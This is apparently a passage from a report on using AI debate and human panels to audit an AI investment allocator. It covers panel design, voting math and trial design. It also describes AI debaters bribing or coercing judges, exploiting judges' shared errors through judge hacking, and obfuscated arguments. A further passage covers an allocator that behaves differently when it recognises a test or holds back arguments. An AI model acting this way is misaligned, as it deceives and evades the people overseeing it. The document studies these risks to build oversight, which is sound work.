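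This theorem alone is not a good enough reason to adopt the method for an audit. It concerns the average rewards of systems trained on many debates, and the researchers say they have not proved that a judge can always tell which side is right, so a panel ruling on a single purchase gets no guarantee. The current proof also dates only from July 2026, when a revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability. A fund could still borrow one idea and have the critic give a probability for each supporting claim, as well as for the whole decision.

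### Investment cases that survive a mistake

Neither proposal discusses valuation models, so we can only infer how well they fit. Provability is plausible for contract terms and calculations but not for long-range forecasts. Stability depends on the price as well as the model. At $20 billion, the grid purchase is fragile, because a single false leaf turns an apparent gain into a loss. At $15 billion, it would beat the hurdle rate even with no growth and a 10% lower payment next year, since $0.9 billion / 0.055 is $16.4 billion.

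A fund could therefore require the allocator to show that a purchase still passes if any one of its main assumptions fails. A program can test this by changing the inputs one at a time. If several assumptions depend on the same regulator, the program should change them together, because they could all fail at once. The rule would reduce the losses from a hidden error, but the fund would also turn down good investments with thin margins, and prices in a competitive auction may leave it little margin for error.

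A case may not need a critic if its result stays the same when a small share of the answers behind it are wrong. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether two AI systems will be equally capable and whether one of them will be truthful. For such cases, they prove that a judge can instead verify a single system's work by spot checks.

Suppose a conclusion based on 5,000 judgements can be false only if more than 10% of them are wrong. If it is false, checking 30 at random would catch at least one error about 96% of the time, because 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96. Thirty checks would also be enough for 50,000 judgements. For a tree of 64 leaves, 30 checks save little work, and if one false leaf is enough to ruin the purchase, random checks are likely to miss it. The proofs also require other safeguards, such as preventing the AI system from changing its answers after it learns which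 ones the judge will examine.

### When the check itself goes wrong

All of these methods end with a person checking something. Zhang and colleagues separate two ways in which that check can fail. A check may pass a false claim even when the person carries it out perfectly, or the person may carry it out wrongly. If q bounds the chance of the first and the person checks correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes with probability at most

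1 − c(1 − q)

In the grid case, suppose the clause does say that charges rise automatically by 1%, but another clause caps the total increase. An auditor who reads only the first clause will approve a false claim about growth, even if they read that clause correctly. Misreading "up to 1%" as "1%" is the other kind of error. With invented figures of 20% for q and 95% for c, a false claim passes up to 24% of the time. A second careful reading that raises c to 99% lowers this only to about 21%. If the auditor instead searches the rest of the contract for exceptions, and this reduces q to 5%, the rate falls to about 10%.

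Splitting a large check into small ones helps only when the small ones are much easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), using the same total human effort for each. The target is to accept false answers at most 5% of the time and true answers at least 90% of the time.

| Method | Highest chance of accepting a false answer | Lowest chance of accepting a true answer |
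|---|---|---|
| One exact calculation | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The exact calculation misses the first target because the person sometimes makes a mistake, whereas the five tests together meet both targets. But the researchers assumed these human error rates rather than measuring them. When they halved the mental effort they had assumed for the exact calculation, the calculation met both targets, accepting a false answer at most 3.4% of the time and a true one at least 96.6% of the time.

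Their formula also shows why an obfuscated argument is hard for people to audit by sampling. If one of 64 leaves is false and auditors check leaves at random, each correct check has a 63/64 chance of missing it. With c at 95%, the panel would need 201 passed checks, some of them repeats, before the formula capped the risk of accepting a false case at 5%. If one failed check were enough for rejection, the guaranteed chance of a sound case passing all 201 would be only about one in 30,000. A critic that can identify the false leaf spares the panel nearly all of these checks.

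People may also judge a leaf badly because they see too little of the tree. In 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The auditor who checks the grid clause should therefore see the claims above it and the rest of the contract. The auditor should be asked whether anything in the contract prevents an automatic 1% increase, not just whether one sentence appears to promise it.

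## Seating the panel and turning its votes into a ruling

A second auditor protects a fund against a misread clause only if the two auditors don't misread it in the same way. The same applies to a whole panel. Suppose five members vote on whether the critic is right, each has a 65% chance of voting correctly, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them vote correctly is

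10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.765

so the majority is right about 76% of the time. This is an instance of the *Condorcet jury theorem*. If members err independently and each is right more than half the time, adding members makes the majority more accurate. If each is right less than half the time, adding members makes it less accurate.

| Accuracy of each member | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
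|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72% | 76% | 83% |
| 56.4% | 60% | 62% | 65% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 38% |

The middle row shows the possible effect of a single rhetorical device. If the wrong side used it to move every member by the 8.6 percentage points that Liu and colleagues measured, a panel of five would be right only 62% of the time. A panel of nine would be right 65% of the time, no more often than one member whom nobody had influenced.

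Members can also make the same mistakes without being manipulated, because some cases mislead almost everyone. One way to model this is to let the members' chance of being right vary from case to case, with an average of p and a variance of ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p at 65% and ρ at 0.2, a panel of five is right 70% of the time. Even an enormous panel would be right only 75% of the time, slightly less often than five independent members. A fund should therefore put less effort into enlarging the panel than into finding members who make different mistakes.

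### AI jurors

AI jurors would be cheap and always available, but their errors are highly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries built from a single Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 within those built from a single MiniMax model. At 0.7, a majority vote of five jurors who are each right 65% of the time is right 65.5% of the time, barely better than one juror alone. The model of shared errors described above typically predicted the juries' accuracy to within a percentage point, while the assumption of independence was typically off by eight or nine points. Juries that mixed models from different developers were also less accurate than independence would predict.

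Two other studies found little benefit from voting. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, formed all ten possible three-member juries from their five best small judges, and voting added 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any test set. On 83 cases where a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong, the middle verdict of three language models matched its wrong answer 82 times. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, but a fund could not rely on those three jurors to catch Jev's errors.

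### Juries as a defence against judge hacking

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that diverse juries could make judge hacking harder. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports their prediction that a larger jury won't help if its members share the same systematic error. A jury whose members have different weaknesses gives the debater no single error to exploit.

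They also argue that a jury has to be reliable even on the claims it judges worst, since a debater could steer it toward them. A panel's average accuracy may be a poor guide to this. Suppose members are right 65% of the time overall but only 45% of the time about how quickly power lines wear out. If the allocator moves the dispute to that question, a panel of five would be right 41% of the time. Replacing one member with an engineer who understands power lines could help more on that question than adding four accountants.

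### What happened when groups judged debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* offers initial evidence on human juries. After 216 participants had read a debate and voted, the researchers sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members never spoke as a group. Most members had started with the right general view of the topic in half the groups, and with the wrong one in the other half.

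The researchers counted the votes in two ways. Under simple majority voting, 31 of the 72 groups (43.1%) were right before the debate and 45 (62.5%) were right after it. Under *confidence-weighted voting*, each vote is weighted by the member's confidence, from 0 to 100, so one member at 90 outvotes two at 40. With this method, 33 groups (45.8%) were right before the debate and 47 (65.3%) were right after it. Both improvements are statistically significant, but a rough 95% interval around the final 65.3% runs from 54% to 76%.

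The debate probably accounts for most of that improvement. Individuals in the study's larger pool were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, close to the groups' accuracy. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did, both before and after people read a debate.

The members' starting views made a much bigger difference. With weighted votes, debate raised accuracy from 72% to 86% in groups where most members had started with the right view. In groups where most had started with the wrong view, it raised accuracy from 19% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right. A fund that recruits its whole panel from people with one view of infrastructure could end up with a group that mostly starts out wrong.

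In a separate experiment, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person instead discussed the debate with two AI judges, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

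These people had all read the same short text, so they had few facts to exchange. An engineer and an accountant who have examined different parts of a file have more to tell each other. The study also cites Navajas and colleagues (2018), who found that even one-minute discussions in small groups improved collective estimates.

The researchers then had panels of three or seven AI judges discuss debates over three rounds. They gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and the rest a false one, so that one group outnumbered the other by one. In panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers more often than those in the majority. Minority judges given the true belief dropped a correct answer more often than minority judges given the false belief adopted one (25.8% against 17.7% with three judges, 16.5% against 8.6% with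 seven). The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five models and various personas. With seven judges, 11.1% of minority judges given the true belief dropped the correct answer, while 27.8% of those given the false belief adopted it.

Only the reversal in seven-judge panels is statistically clear. Discussion raised these mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not help uniform panels. Because the researchers changed the models and the personas together, they can't tell which made the difference. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy.

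Requiring agreement did the most damage. When panels of three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges gave in, and the share of correct group decisions fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. People may resist such pressure better, but a fund still has little reason to require unanimity, which would hide how divided the panel was.

A sensible procedure is for members to privately record a vote and a probability, discuss, and then vote again. The fund keeps both sets of votes. Members who switched should name the document or calculation that changed their minds.

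How much weight to give confidence is less certain. If members err independently, the ideal weight for a member who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a member who is right 80% of the time should count about 3.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. Stated confidence is only a rough substitute for p, and an overconfident member could dominate the panel. Liu and colleagues found no association between the uncertainty people expressed in their written reasons and their accuracy, so cautious wording is no better a guide. A fund could start with equal votes and introduce weights once it has a record of each member's accuracy.

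### Specialists, auditors and lay members

None of these experiments compared professions, so the evidence on how to mix panel members is indirect. Finance specialists can follow a valuation without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examined 12 debates on a logic task in which its best AI judge had ruled wrongly. The judge's logical errors caused 11 of the 12 wrong rulings, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. A panel in which nobody can follow the critic's calculation could fail in the same way. But specialists with similar training may miss the same errors, and some will have worked for the fund or hope to.

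*General auditors* know how to test a document and read a mandate. They may be less comfortable with a valuation model, but this matters less if the critic can narrow the dispute to a clause or a single input. *Lay members* can speak for savers and are less likely to share the profession's assumptions, but they may guess. If three members are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right 72% of the time. Adding two members who guess at random lowers this to 67%.

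A reasonable first panel might have two finance specialists from different fields, two general auditors and one lay member, all of whom have scored better than chance on practice cases before getting a vote. Who is selected may matter less when a critic is present, because Khan and colleagues found that human judges' accuracy varied less in debate than in consultancy.

### Independence, rotation and workload

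The fund should not appoint the people who audit its allocator. A national audit office or the fund's owners could appoint them for a fixed term that the fund can't renew, and bar them from working for the fund or either AI supplier for some time afterwards. Their pay should not depend on how they rule.

An AI system could also pressure panel members directly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that debaters might try to bribe or coerce a judge, and that the judge only has to believe the promise or threat for it to work. If the allocator manages the members' own pensions, even a brief remark could serve as a bribe or threat. The systems should therefore have no contact with members outside the logged hearing, and members should report anything a system says about their personal interests.

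A panel also needs its own budget. Michael and colleagues compare debate with adversarial litigation and note that in American criminal cases, unequal resources between prosecution and defence distort the results. If the panel relies on the fund to pay for outside experts, the fund can create a similar imbalance by refusing.

Rotation makes it harder to tailor arguments to particular people. The fund could draw five members from a pool of 20 after both systems have submitted their opening statements, which allows 15,504 different panels. Staggered terms would keep some experienced members in the pool while others leave. Rotation doesn't remove errors that the whole pool shares, so new members should come from different backgrounds.

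Members also need enough time to read. Khan and colleagues attributed 25 wrong verdicts in debates at least partly to judges who misread the debate or missed key evidence. For example, 40 hearings a year with five members spending two days on each would take 400 working days, or 20 days per person in a pool of 20. If members have less time than that, the fund should hold fewer hearings rather than shorten each one.

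The fund can also check that members are paying attention. Before voting, participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* answered a question about an uncontested point that favoured neither side, and the researchers excluded those who failed. An auditor who fails could reread the transcript before voting.

### From a majority to a decision

A verdict for the critic doesn't necessarily mean that the fund should refuse the purchase. In the grid case, suppose the contracts are harder to interpret than before, and the panel has to judge whether they guarantee 1% growth. If they do, the concessions are worth $2.2 billion more than the price, and if they don't, they are worth $1.8 billion less. Before the hearing, there is a 20% chance that the guarantee is missing. The panel is right 76.5% of the time, whether or not there is a flaw. If it finds for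 the critic, the chance of a flaw becomes

(0.2 × 0.765) / (0.2 × 0.765 + 0.8 × 0.235) ≈ 45%

The panel rules for the critic in about 34% of such cases, and more than half of those rulings are wrong, because sound proposals are four times as common as flawed ones.

As before, buying pays if 1% growth is more than 45% likely, so refusing pays only if the chance of a flaw is above 55%. After this verdict, the chance of a flaw is about 45%, and buying is still worth about $0.4 billion on average. So the fund would do better to buy whichever way this panel ruled.

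But the right ruling here is to refer the question to a lawyer who specialises in energy contracts. Suppose the lawyer reads the guarantee correctly 90% of the time. If the lawyer finds no guarantee, the chance of a flaw rises to 88% and the fund refuses. If the lawyer finds a guarantee, the chance of a flaw falls to 8% and the fund buys. Following this advice raises the expected gain from about $0.4 billion to $1.0 billion, before the lawyer's fee. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the deal in the meantime is below about 60%.

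If the panel had found for the allocator, the chance of a flaw would be only 7%. Consulting the lawyer would then be pointless, because even an adverse opinion would raise that chance to 41%, and the fund would still buy. The panel is useful despite its errors because its rulings let the fund skip consultations that wouldn't change the decision. Over many such proposals, the average gain is $1.40 billion if the fund always buys, $1.55 billion if it always consults the lawyer, and $1.61 billion if it consults the lawyer only when the panel finds for the critic.

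These figures depend on several simplifications:

- Growth is either 1% or nothing.
- Money the fund doesn't spend here earns the hurdle rate.
- The fund cares only about the average result, so a loss hurts no more than an equal gain helps.
- The members and the lawyer err independently.
- Somebody has a sound basis for the 20%, such as the share of similar claims that turned out to be false.

The right decision depends heavily on the starting estimate. If that estimate were 40%, a verdict for the critic would raise the chance of a flaw to 68%, and refusing would be better than buying.

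The size of the majority is also informative. This table shows how the chance of a flaw changes from 20% after each possible vote for the critic, assuming each panel member is right 65% of the time.

| Vote for the critic | Errors independent | Errors correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 4 to 1 | 62% | 39% |
| 5 to 0 | 85% | 59% |

If the members' errors are independent, a 4 to 1 vote is enough to justify refusal. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, only a unanimous vote is enough, and just barely. The panel should therefore report the vote count and each member's probability, not just the winner.

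### Five possible rulings

If a panel could only approve or refuse, it would have to choose between two poor options in the grid case. A fund could instead allow five rulings.

| Ruling | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Avoids delay when no objection would change the decision | May reassure the board more than a fallible panel should |
| Approve a smaller purchase | Limits the loss if the panel is wrong | Lets a divided panel avoid the disputed question |
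| Return for evidence | Costs little when a missing document would settle the claim | The allocator may keep refiling until a panel accepts |
| Refer to outside experts | Suits evidence the panel has but can't interpret | Costs money, and the experts may share the panel's errors |
| Refuse | Stops a purchase that breaks the mandate or probably loses money | Gives up good investments when the panel is wrong |

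Approving half the grid purchase would reduce the possible loss to $0.9 billion but also halve the expected gain. The smaller purchase makes sense for a fund that could not easily absorb the larger loss, or could buy the rest once it knows more. Since the panel doesn't choose investments, it should approve a smaller purchase only if the allocator has filed that size as an alternative. To prevent endless refiling, the fund can let the allocator refile each proposal only once and give the second panel the first panel's record.

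The ballot should let members reject both sides' claims. On Elasky and colleagues' form, the judge marked each debater correct or incorrect and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%, so both could be marked right or both wrong. In the grid case, the allocator might say that the contracts guarantee 1% growth, while the critic might say that they rule out growth. If the contracts leave growth to the regulator, both are wrong, and forcing members to name a winner would make one false claim look true.

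### Burden of proof and ties

The side with the *burden of proof* loses a point if the evidence doesn't settle it. Kenton and colleagues put much of this burden on the solver. Their judge could accept well-known mathematical facts without proof, but had to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without proving it, partly because the solver might cite results that don't exist.

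A fund could adopt a similar rule. The allocator would not have to prove last year's official inflation rate, but a private study of electricity demand would count only if the whole study were in the file. The allocator chose the investment and had the first chance to collect evidence, so a ruling against it is reasonable when a necessary document is missing. The critic should have to prove its own factual accusations, for example that the allocator hid an unfavourable estimate. Otherwise, it could delay any purchase by making accusations the allocator can't disprove.

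The burden of proof for the purchase as a whole is better stated as a probability. In the grid case, requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt that the guarantee exists, rather than a 45% chance, would make the fund turn down many good investments. The threshold would be higher if a loss could force the fund to cut pensions. It also changes after the money is committed, because selling at a discount has its own cost.

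Michael and colleagues expect penalising exposed lies to become more useful as debaters get stronger, though a dishonest debater may persuade the judge that its honest opponent lied. The panel should therefore record a false statement separately from its ruling on the purchase. This record gives the fund a reason to replace or retrain the system responsible without giving up a good investment.

An odd number of members prevents most ties, but someone may be ill or abstain. A tie suggests that the case is hard, so it is better to return the proposal for one specified piece of evidence, or refer it if no such evidence exists. If the deadline passes first, the probability threshold should decide. When members are equally accurate, a tied vote provides no evidence either way, so the chance of a flaw stays at 20% and the fund should buy. If ties always went to one side, whether critic or allocator,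 that side would have an incentive to confuse the panel.

### Whether the ruling binds

If the panel's ruling isn't binding, the fund's managers may treat the hearing as a formality, especially when a deal is popular. But a binding refusal gives auditors control over investments they could not have judged on their own, and makes them partly responsible for the fund's results.

Binding rulings are easiest to justify where a mistake would do little harm. A panel could have the power to require a missing document or an outside opinion, since the fund loses little if the request was unnecessary. It could also block a purchase that plainly exceeds a written limit in the mandate. For other refusals, the board could keep the final decision but have to explain in writing, before the money moves, why it is overruling the panel. The explanation should address the evidence that decided the vote and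 go into the sealed file with the members' probabilities, so that later reviewers can compare the board's judgment with the panel's.

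## Testing the procedure on cases with known answers

The fund should know how often a panel is right before letting its rulings delay purchases. Live hearings can't show this, because a sound purchase may still lose money, so the fund has to run a trial on files with known answers. Nobody appears to have done this with human auditors and investment files. The trial below is therefore a proposed design, though most of its parts come from experiments on other tasks.

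### Where known answers come from

The most plentiful source is the *seeded case*, usually a sound investment file in which someone has planted an error. For example:

- *A formula error.* The valuation model for the grid concessions adds inflation to the payments twice.
- *A misread contract.* The filing treats an increase in charges as automatic when the operator may only apply for it.
- *An undisclosed factor bet.* The filing credits skill in picking companies for a gain that really comes from holding volatile shares.

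An allocator could make the last of these mistakes sincerely. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, had ten leading language models trade Chinese shares over the period January 2024 to April 2026. They then split each model's return into the parts due to market movement, common styles such as volatility, and stock selection. The market and styles explained most of the returns. Stock selection added roughly nothing for one model and lost money for the other nine.

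Whoever plants an error should do so before the allocator writes its case, for example by altering a cell in the valuation model. The allocator will then sincerely defend the flawed purchase, whereas it might disown a sentence inserted into its finished filing. Each flawed file should also have a version that lacks the error but is otherwise identical, so that panel members can't learn to spot flawed files by their length or subject. No member should see both versions.

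The fund's archive may contain past decisions that rested on a false fact, such as traffic figures that a port operator later corrected. A poor return alone would not make a decision a suitable test case. Archived errors are more realistic than planted ones, but the test can use only those that somebody eventually found, which were probably easier to detect.

The answer to a forecast that resolves in the coming weeks can't be in any model's training data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests language models on economic indicators before their official release. A fund could hold a hearing on next month's inflation figure and have each panel member record a probability. One result can't show whether a forecast was reasonable, so these cases test the members' probabilities over many forecasts and provide little evidence about any single ruling.

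Somebody has to check the known answers, whatever their source. Elasky and colleagues report that in their earlier programming experiments, judges seemed to approve 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. They traced the difference to faulty tasks and tests. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters' programs gave ten, the judge approved them, and the test counted the approval as a mistake. A mostly automated review flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

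A supposedly sound investment file could likewise contain an error that nobody planted. Someone who doesn't know how the panel heard the case should re-examine every file on which the panel and the answer key disagree. They should also re-examine some files on which the two agree, because correcting the key only where they disagree would make the panel look more accurate than it is.

### Why old market episodes are poor tests

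Replaying a famous episode, such as the purchase of bank shares in 2007, would save the work of planting errors, but the models' training data may include the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a language model often reproduced past economic and financial figures almost exactly. Hiding identifying details and telling the model not to use information from after the historical date did not prevent this. If the critic can recall the crash, the test will overstate how well debate works.

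Zhu and colleagues show that a familiar name can change a model's trading decision. Their trading agents received only prices and figures calculated from them. When one model could also see the share codes, it described a company as a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more. When the researchers hid the codes and gave it the same numbers, it declined to trade in all 25 cases.

Hiding names works better for prices than for text. Ten models tried to identify shares from Zhu and colleagues' disguised price data, and none got the right share on its first guess more than 3% of the time. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed names, dates and price moves from company news. Commercial models still picked the right company out of four in the same sector in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. The two results are not directly comparable,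 because picking one company out of four is much easier than naming one out of 300. But an investment file full of contracts and descriptions is more like news than a price series. A model can recognise a company without remembering its returns, so these figures show only that memory could have affected the models' answers.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 trading studies in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*. They found that the question of what the model might have memorized applied to 16 of the studies, of which 11 reported nothing about it and none documented it fully. They also point out that a model may have memorized an outcome even if it doesn't produce it when asked. Testing only on events after the model's training ended reduces the risk, but market conditions may also have changed, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that the earlier success came from memorization.

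Private files and future events are the safest test material. If a file concerns a listed company, a program can flag every factual statement in the debate that has no source in the file. Zhu and colleagues reason similarly that, because their data contained nothing about companies' businesses, any mention of a brand must have come from the model's memory.

### Four arms

The trial compares four ways of presenting the same files, called *arms*:

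1. *File alone.* The member reads the filing and its documents.
2. *File and defence.* The allocator also argues for the purchase and answers questions.
3. *File and one critique.* The critic adds a single written critique, and the allocator does not reply.
4. *Full debate.* Both systems argue under the rules the fund plans to use.

Comparing the third arm with the first shows what a critique adds, and comparing the fourth with the third shows whether the rest of the exchange is worth the time. The second arm represents a board that hears only from its allocator.

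Elasky and colleagues tested the same four conditions with AI judges. The table shows the judges' errors on visual puzzles as a percentage of all cases.

| What the judge saw | Opus: wrong approvals | Opus: wrong refusals | Gemini: wrong approvals | Gemini: wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 16.0 | 21.0 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
| Answer and defence | 27.7 | 2.5 | 18.3 | 0.8 |
| Answer and one critique | 19.2 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
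| Full debate | 18.5 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

The defence reduced the Opus judge's total errors from 37% to 30% but raised wrong approvals from 16.0% to 27.7%. A fund that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the defence helped and would miss the rise in wrong approvals.

The fund should therefore count the two errors separately and decide how much each one costs. Suppose a debate cuts wrong approvals from 40% to 20% of unsound files but raises wrong refusals from 10% to 15% of sound ones. If ten of every 100 real proposals are unsound, the debate prevents two more bad purchases but loses 4.5 more good ones. The debate is worthwhile only if a bad purchase costs more than 2.25 times as much as missing a good one. Before the trial begins, the fund should set its own ratio of these costs and the result it would accept as a pass.

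Each member also records a probability that the file is sound. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so a member with a higher score would have done better to answer 50% every time. Software records the hours each member spends. All four arms should have the same time limit, since debate could otherwise seem to help just because members spent longer on the file.

A member can also be right for the wrong reason. In Elasky and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer described 30% to 75% of the smallest judge's correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format, because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. In a seeded case, the fund can check for this by asking members who refuse a purchase to name the error.

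### How many cases

To tell an accuracy of p₁ from one of p₂, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

rulings. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% *power*. For accuracies of 60% and 75%, this is

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

or about 150 rulings in each arm and 600 in all. If the fund compares three arms with the first and wants to limit the risk of any false alarm to 5%, it needs about 200 in each. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% would take almost 1,500, so a trial of this size can't show that debate has no benefit.

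The sample is also barely large enough to study one kind of error. If half of the 150 files are unsound, each arm has 75 files that could be wrongly approved. Detecting a fall in the rate of wrong approvals from 40% to 20% requires about 79 unsound files per arm.

Full hearings would take too much time. If five members spent two days on each of 600 cases, the trial would take 6,000 working days. In a shorter first stage, a single member could rule on each case from a condensed file that takes half a day. That comes to 300 days, or 15 days each for a pool of 20. A few full panels could follow, to measure how often members make the same mistakes.

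Each of the 150 files can appear in every arm, with a different member ruling on it each time. This can reduce the number of files needed, because difficult files affect every arm equally. If debate corrected the ruling on 20% of the files and made it wrong on 5%, about 85 files would be enough. The reduction will probably be smaller in practice, because differences between members add to the disagreement between arms.

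*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave each person only one debate so that earlier debates wouldn't influence later judgments. A fund with 20 members can't do that. It can instead give each member cases from all four arms in random order, then check whether members judge a file alone differently after they have seen a critic.

The fund should choose word limits and other rules on a separate set of pilot files and fix the plan before opening the main set. Dehkordi and colleagues found that their model did worse on data they had not used for making choices. Its forecasts had an average daily correlation of 0.065 with share price moves in the last period they used for those choices. The correlation fell to 0.020, which was no longer statistically significant, on test data they kept sealed until they had frozen their plan. Trading rules with Sharpe ratios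 as high as 6.8 in the earlier data also failed.

### Two checks on the critic and the panel

The trial can also test for the usable advantage that Elasky and colleagues think debate needs.

The fund should first check whether the critic sorts sound files from unsound ones better than members do with the file alone. The critic records its private verdict on all 150 files before it argues. If it is right about 80% of them and the members about 60%, its arguments could help them. If it is right about only 62%, the fund should look for a better critic before paying for debates. The critic may have an advantage on contracts but not on forecasts, so the fund should also compare results by type of claim, though with 50 files of one type the margin of error would be about 12 points either way.

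The second check is whether members open the documents the critic cites. A document viewer can log this, but members may open a page without checking it. To test for that, the fund can put a wrong page reference or a misread figure into a few critiques and count how many members notice.

Members should also look beyond what the two systems cite. In 35% to 70% of the cases where Elasky and colleagues' judges wrongly approved a program, they had run only tests that one of the debaters had supplied. On the puzzles, nearly all wrong approvals came from judges who accepted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against the proposer's examples. An auditor could make the same mistake by recalculating the allocator's spreadsheet correctly without checking whether the formula is right.

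### The swap test

A critic that wins often may be finding flaws, or it may just be persuasive. To tell which, the fund uses a *swap test*, in which it gives the same critic files on purchases known to be sound, tells it to make the strongest case that each purchase is unsound, and counts how often the panel believes the critic.

Suppose the critic wins 70% of its attacks on unsound files. If 10% of real proposals are unsound and the critic attacks them all, the value of its victories depends on the swap test:

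- If it wins 15% of its attacks on sound files, 34% of the purchases it defeats are unsound.
- If it wins 60% of them, the figure is only 11%, so its victories tell the fund almost nothing.

Even if the critic loses all 75 attacks on sound files, its true success rate against them could be as high as 4%.

The false-objection rates from Elasky and colleagues' experiments don't replace this test, because their critics were free to agree. A fund that lets its critic agree should run the test both with and without the instruction to attack. It should also have the allocator defend files known to be unsound.

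Running the swap test in both the third and fourth arms shows whether the allocator's reply protects a sound file. The reply may fail to do so. In one of Elasky and colleagues' puzzles, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's answer as a 7 and declared the answer impossible. The proposer quoted the row correctly, but the critic repeated its claim. A panel member who opened the answer and checked the row would have settled the dispute in seconds.

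### What a good result leaves open

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because a person who plants an error usually changes one thing, whereas an allocator might choose 20 slightly favourable inputs. The fund should therefore plant some errors that are spread across many inputs, and add real errors to the test set as it finds them.

Comparing two critics' findings gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they find 25, so about 5 remain. This assumes that the critics miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, as leading models seem to, the true number will be higher.

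An allocator may also behave differently when it recognises a test. To hide the tests, the fund can mix seeded files into the real flow of proposals. A designated official can use a sealed list of the seeded files to stop any purchase based on them before money moves. The fund can then show an outside model equal numbers of seeded and real files and ask it which are which. If the model is right much more than half the time, the seeding leaves traces that the allocator could learn to recognise. If the model can't tell the files apart, the allocator still might be able to.

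A panel that resists this year's critic may believe a more skilled one next year, so the fund should repeat the swap test whenever it replaces or retrains either system. Each repeat will need new files, because developers may have trained the systems on the old transcripts. Kenton and colleagues caution that results on tasks involving value judgments or ambiguous answers may differ from those on their mathematics problems.

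Scoring the panel's rulings also fails to detect the lasting influence on auditors that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns about. A fund could look for this by asking panel members about a related investment before and after a debate, then checking whether their answers moved in the allocator's favour without new evidence.

### From good debates to an honest allocator

Even a perfect trial would not show that the allocator is honest. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets out what else would have to be true. It concerns an AI research agent in an isolated data centre and defines honesty as giving correct answers. It makes four main claims: training has made the system good at debating, systems that debate well give mostly correct answers, the error rate stays low while the system is in use, and the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. These claims rest on further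 assumptions, which the table applies to a fund.

| Assumption | What it means for a fund | Can the trial test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training explored every strong strategy | Neither system is holding back a winning argument it doesn't want people to know about | No |
| Obfuscated arguments do not win | A long, flawed case can't succeed because nobody can locate the flaw | Partly, with suitable seeded cases |
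| Human judgments have little systematic error | Auditors do not share beliefs that either system can exploit | Partly, where answers are known |
| Conclusions are stable | Slightly different judgments would not reverse the ruling | Yes, file by file |
| Training continues during use | Developers keep retraining the allocator on its debates | No, and a fund that only reviews decisions does not do this |
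| A few errors do little damage | No small group of bad purchases could seriously harm the fund | No, this depends on their size |

Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to guarantee the first assumption. One of their ideas is to keep training the critic while leaving the allocator unchanged. If the allocator's reward does not fall much, this is some evidence that the allocator had not been holding back. A fund that buys a finished allocator can't run this test, but it can ask the developer for the results.

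They also warn that success in areas with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to areas without them. Every case in the fund's trial has a checkable answer, while many real forecasts do not.

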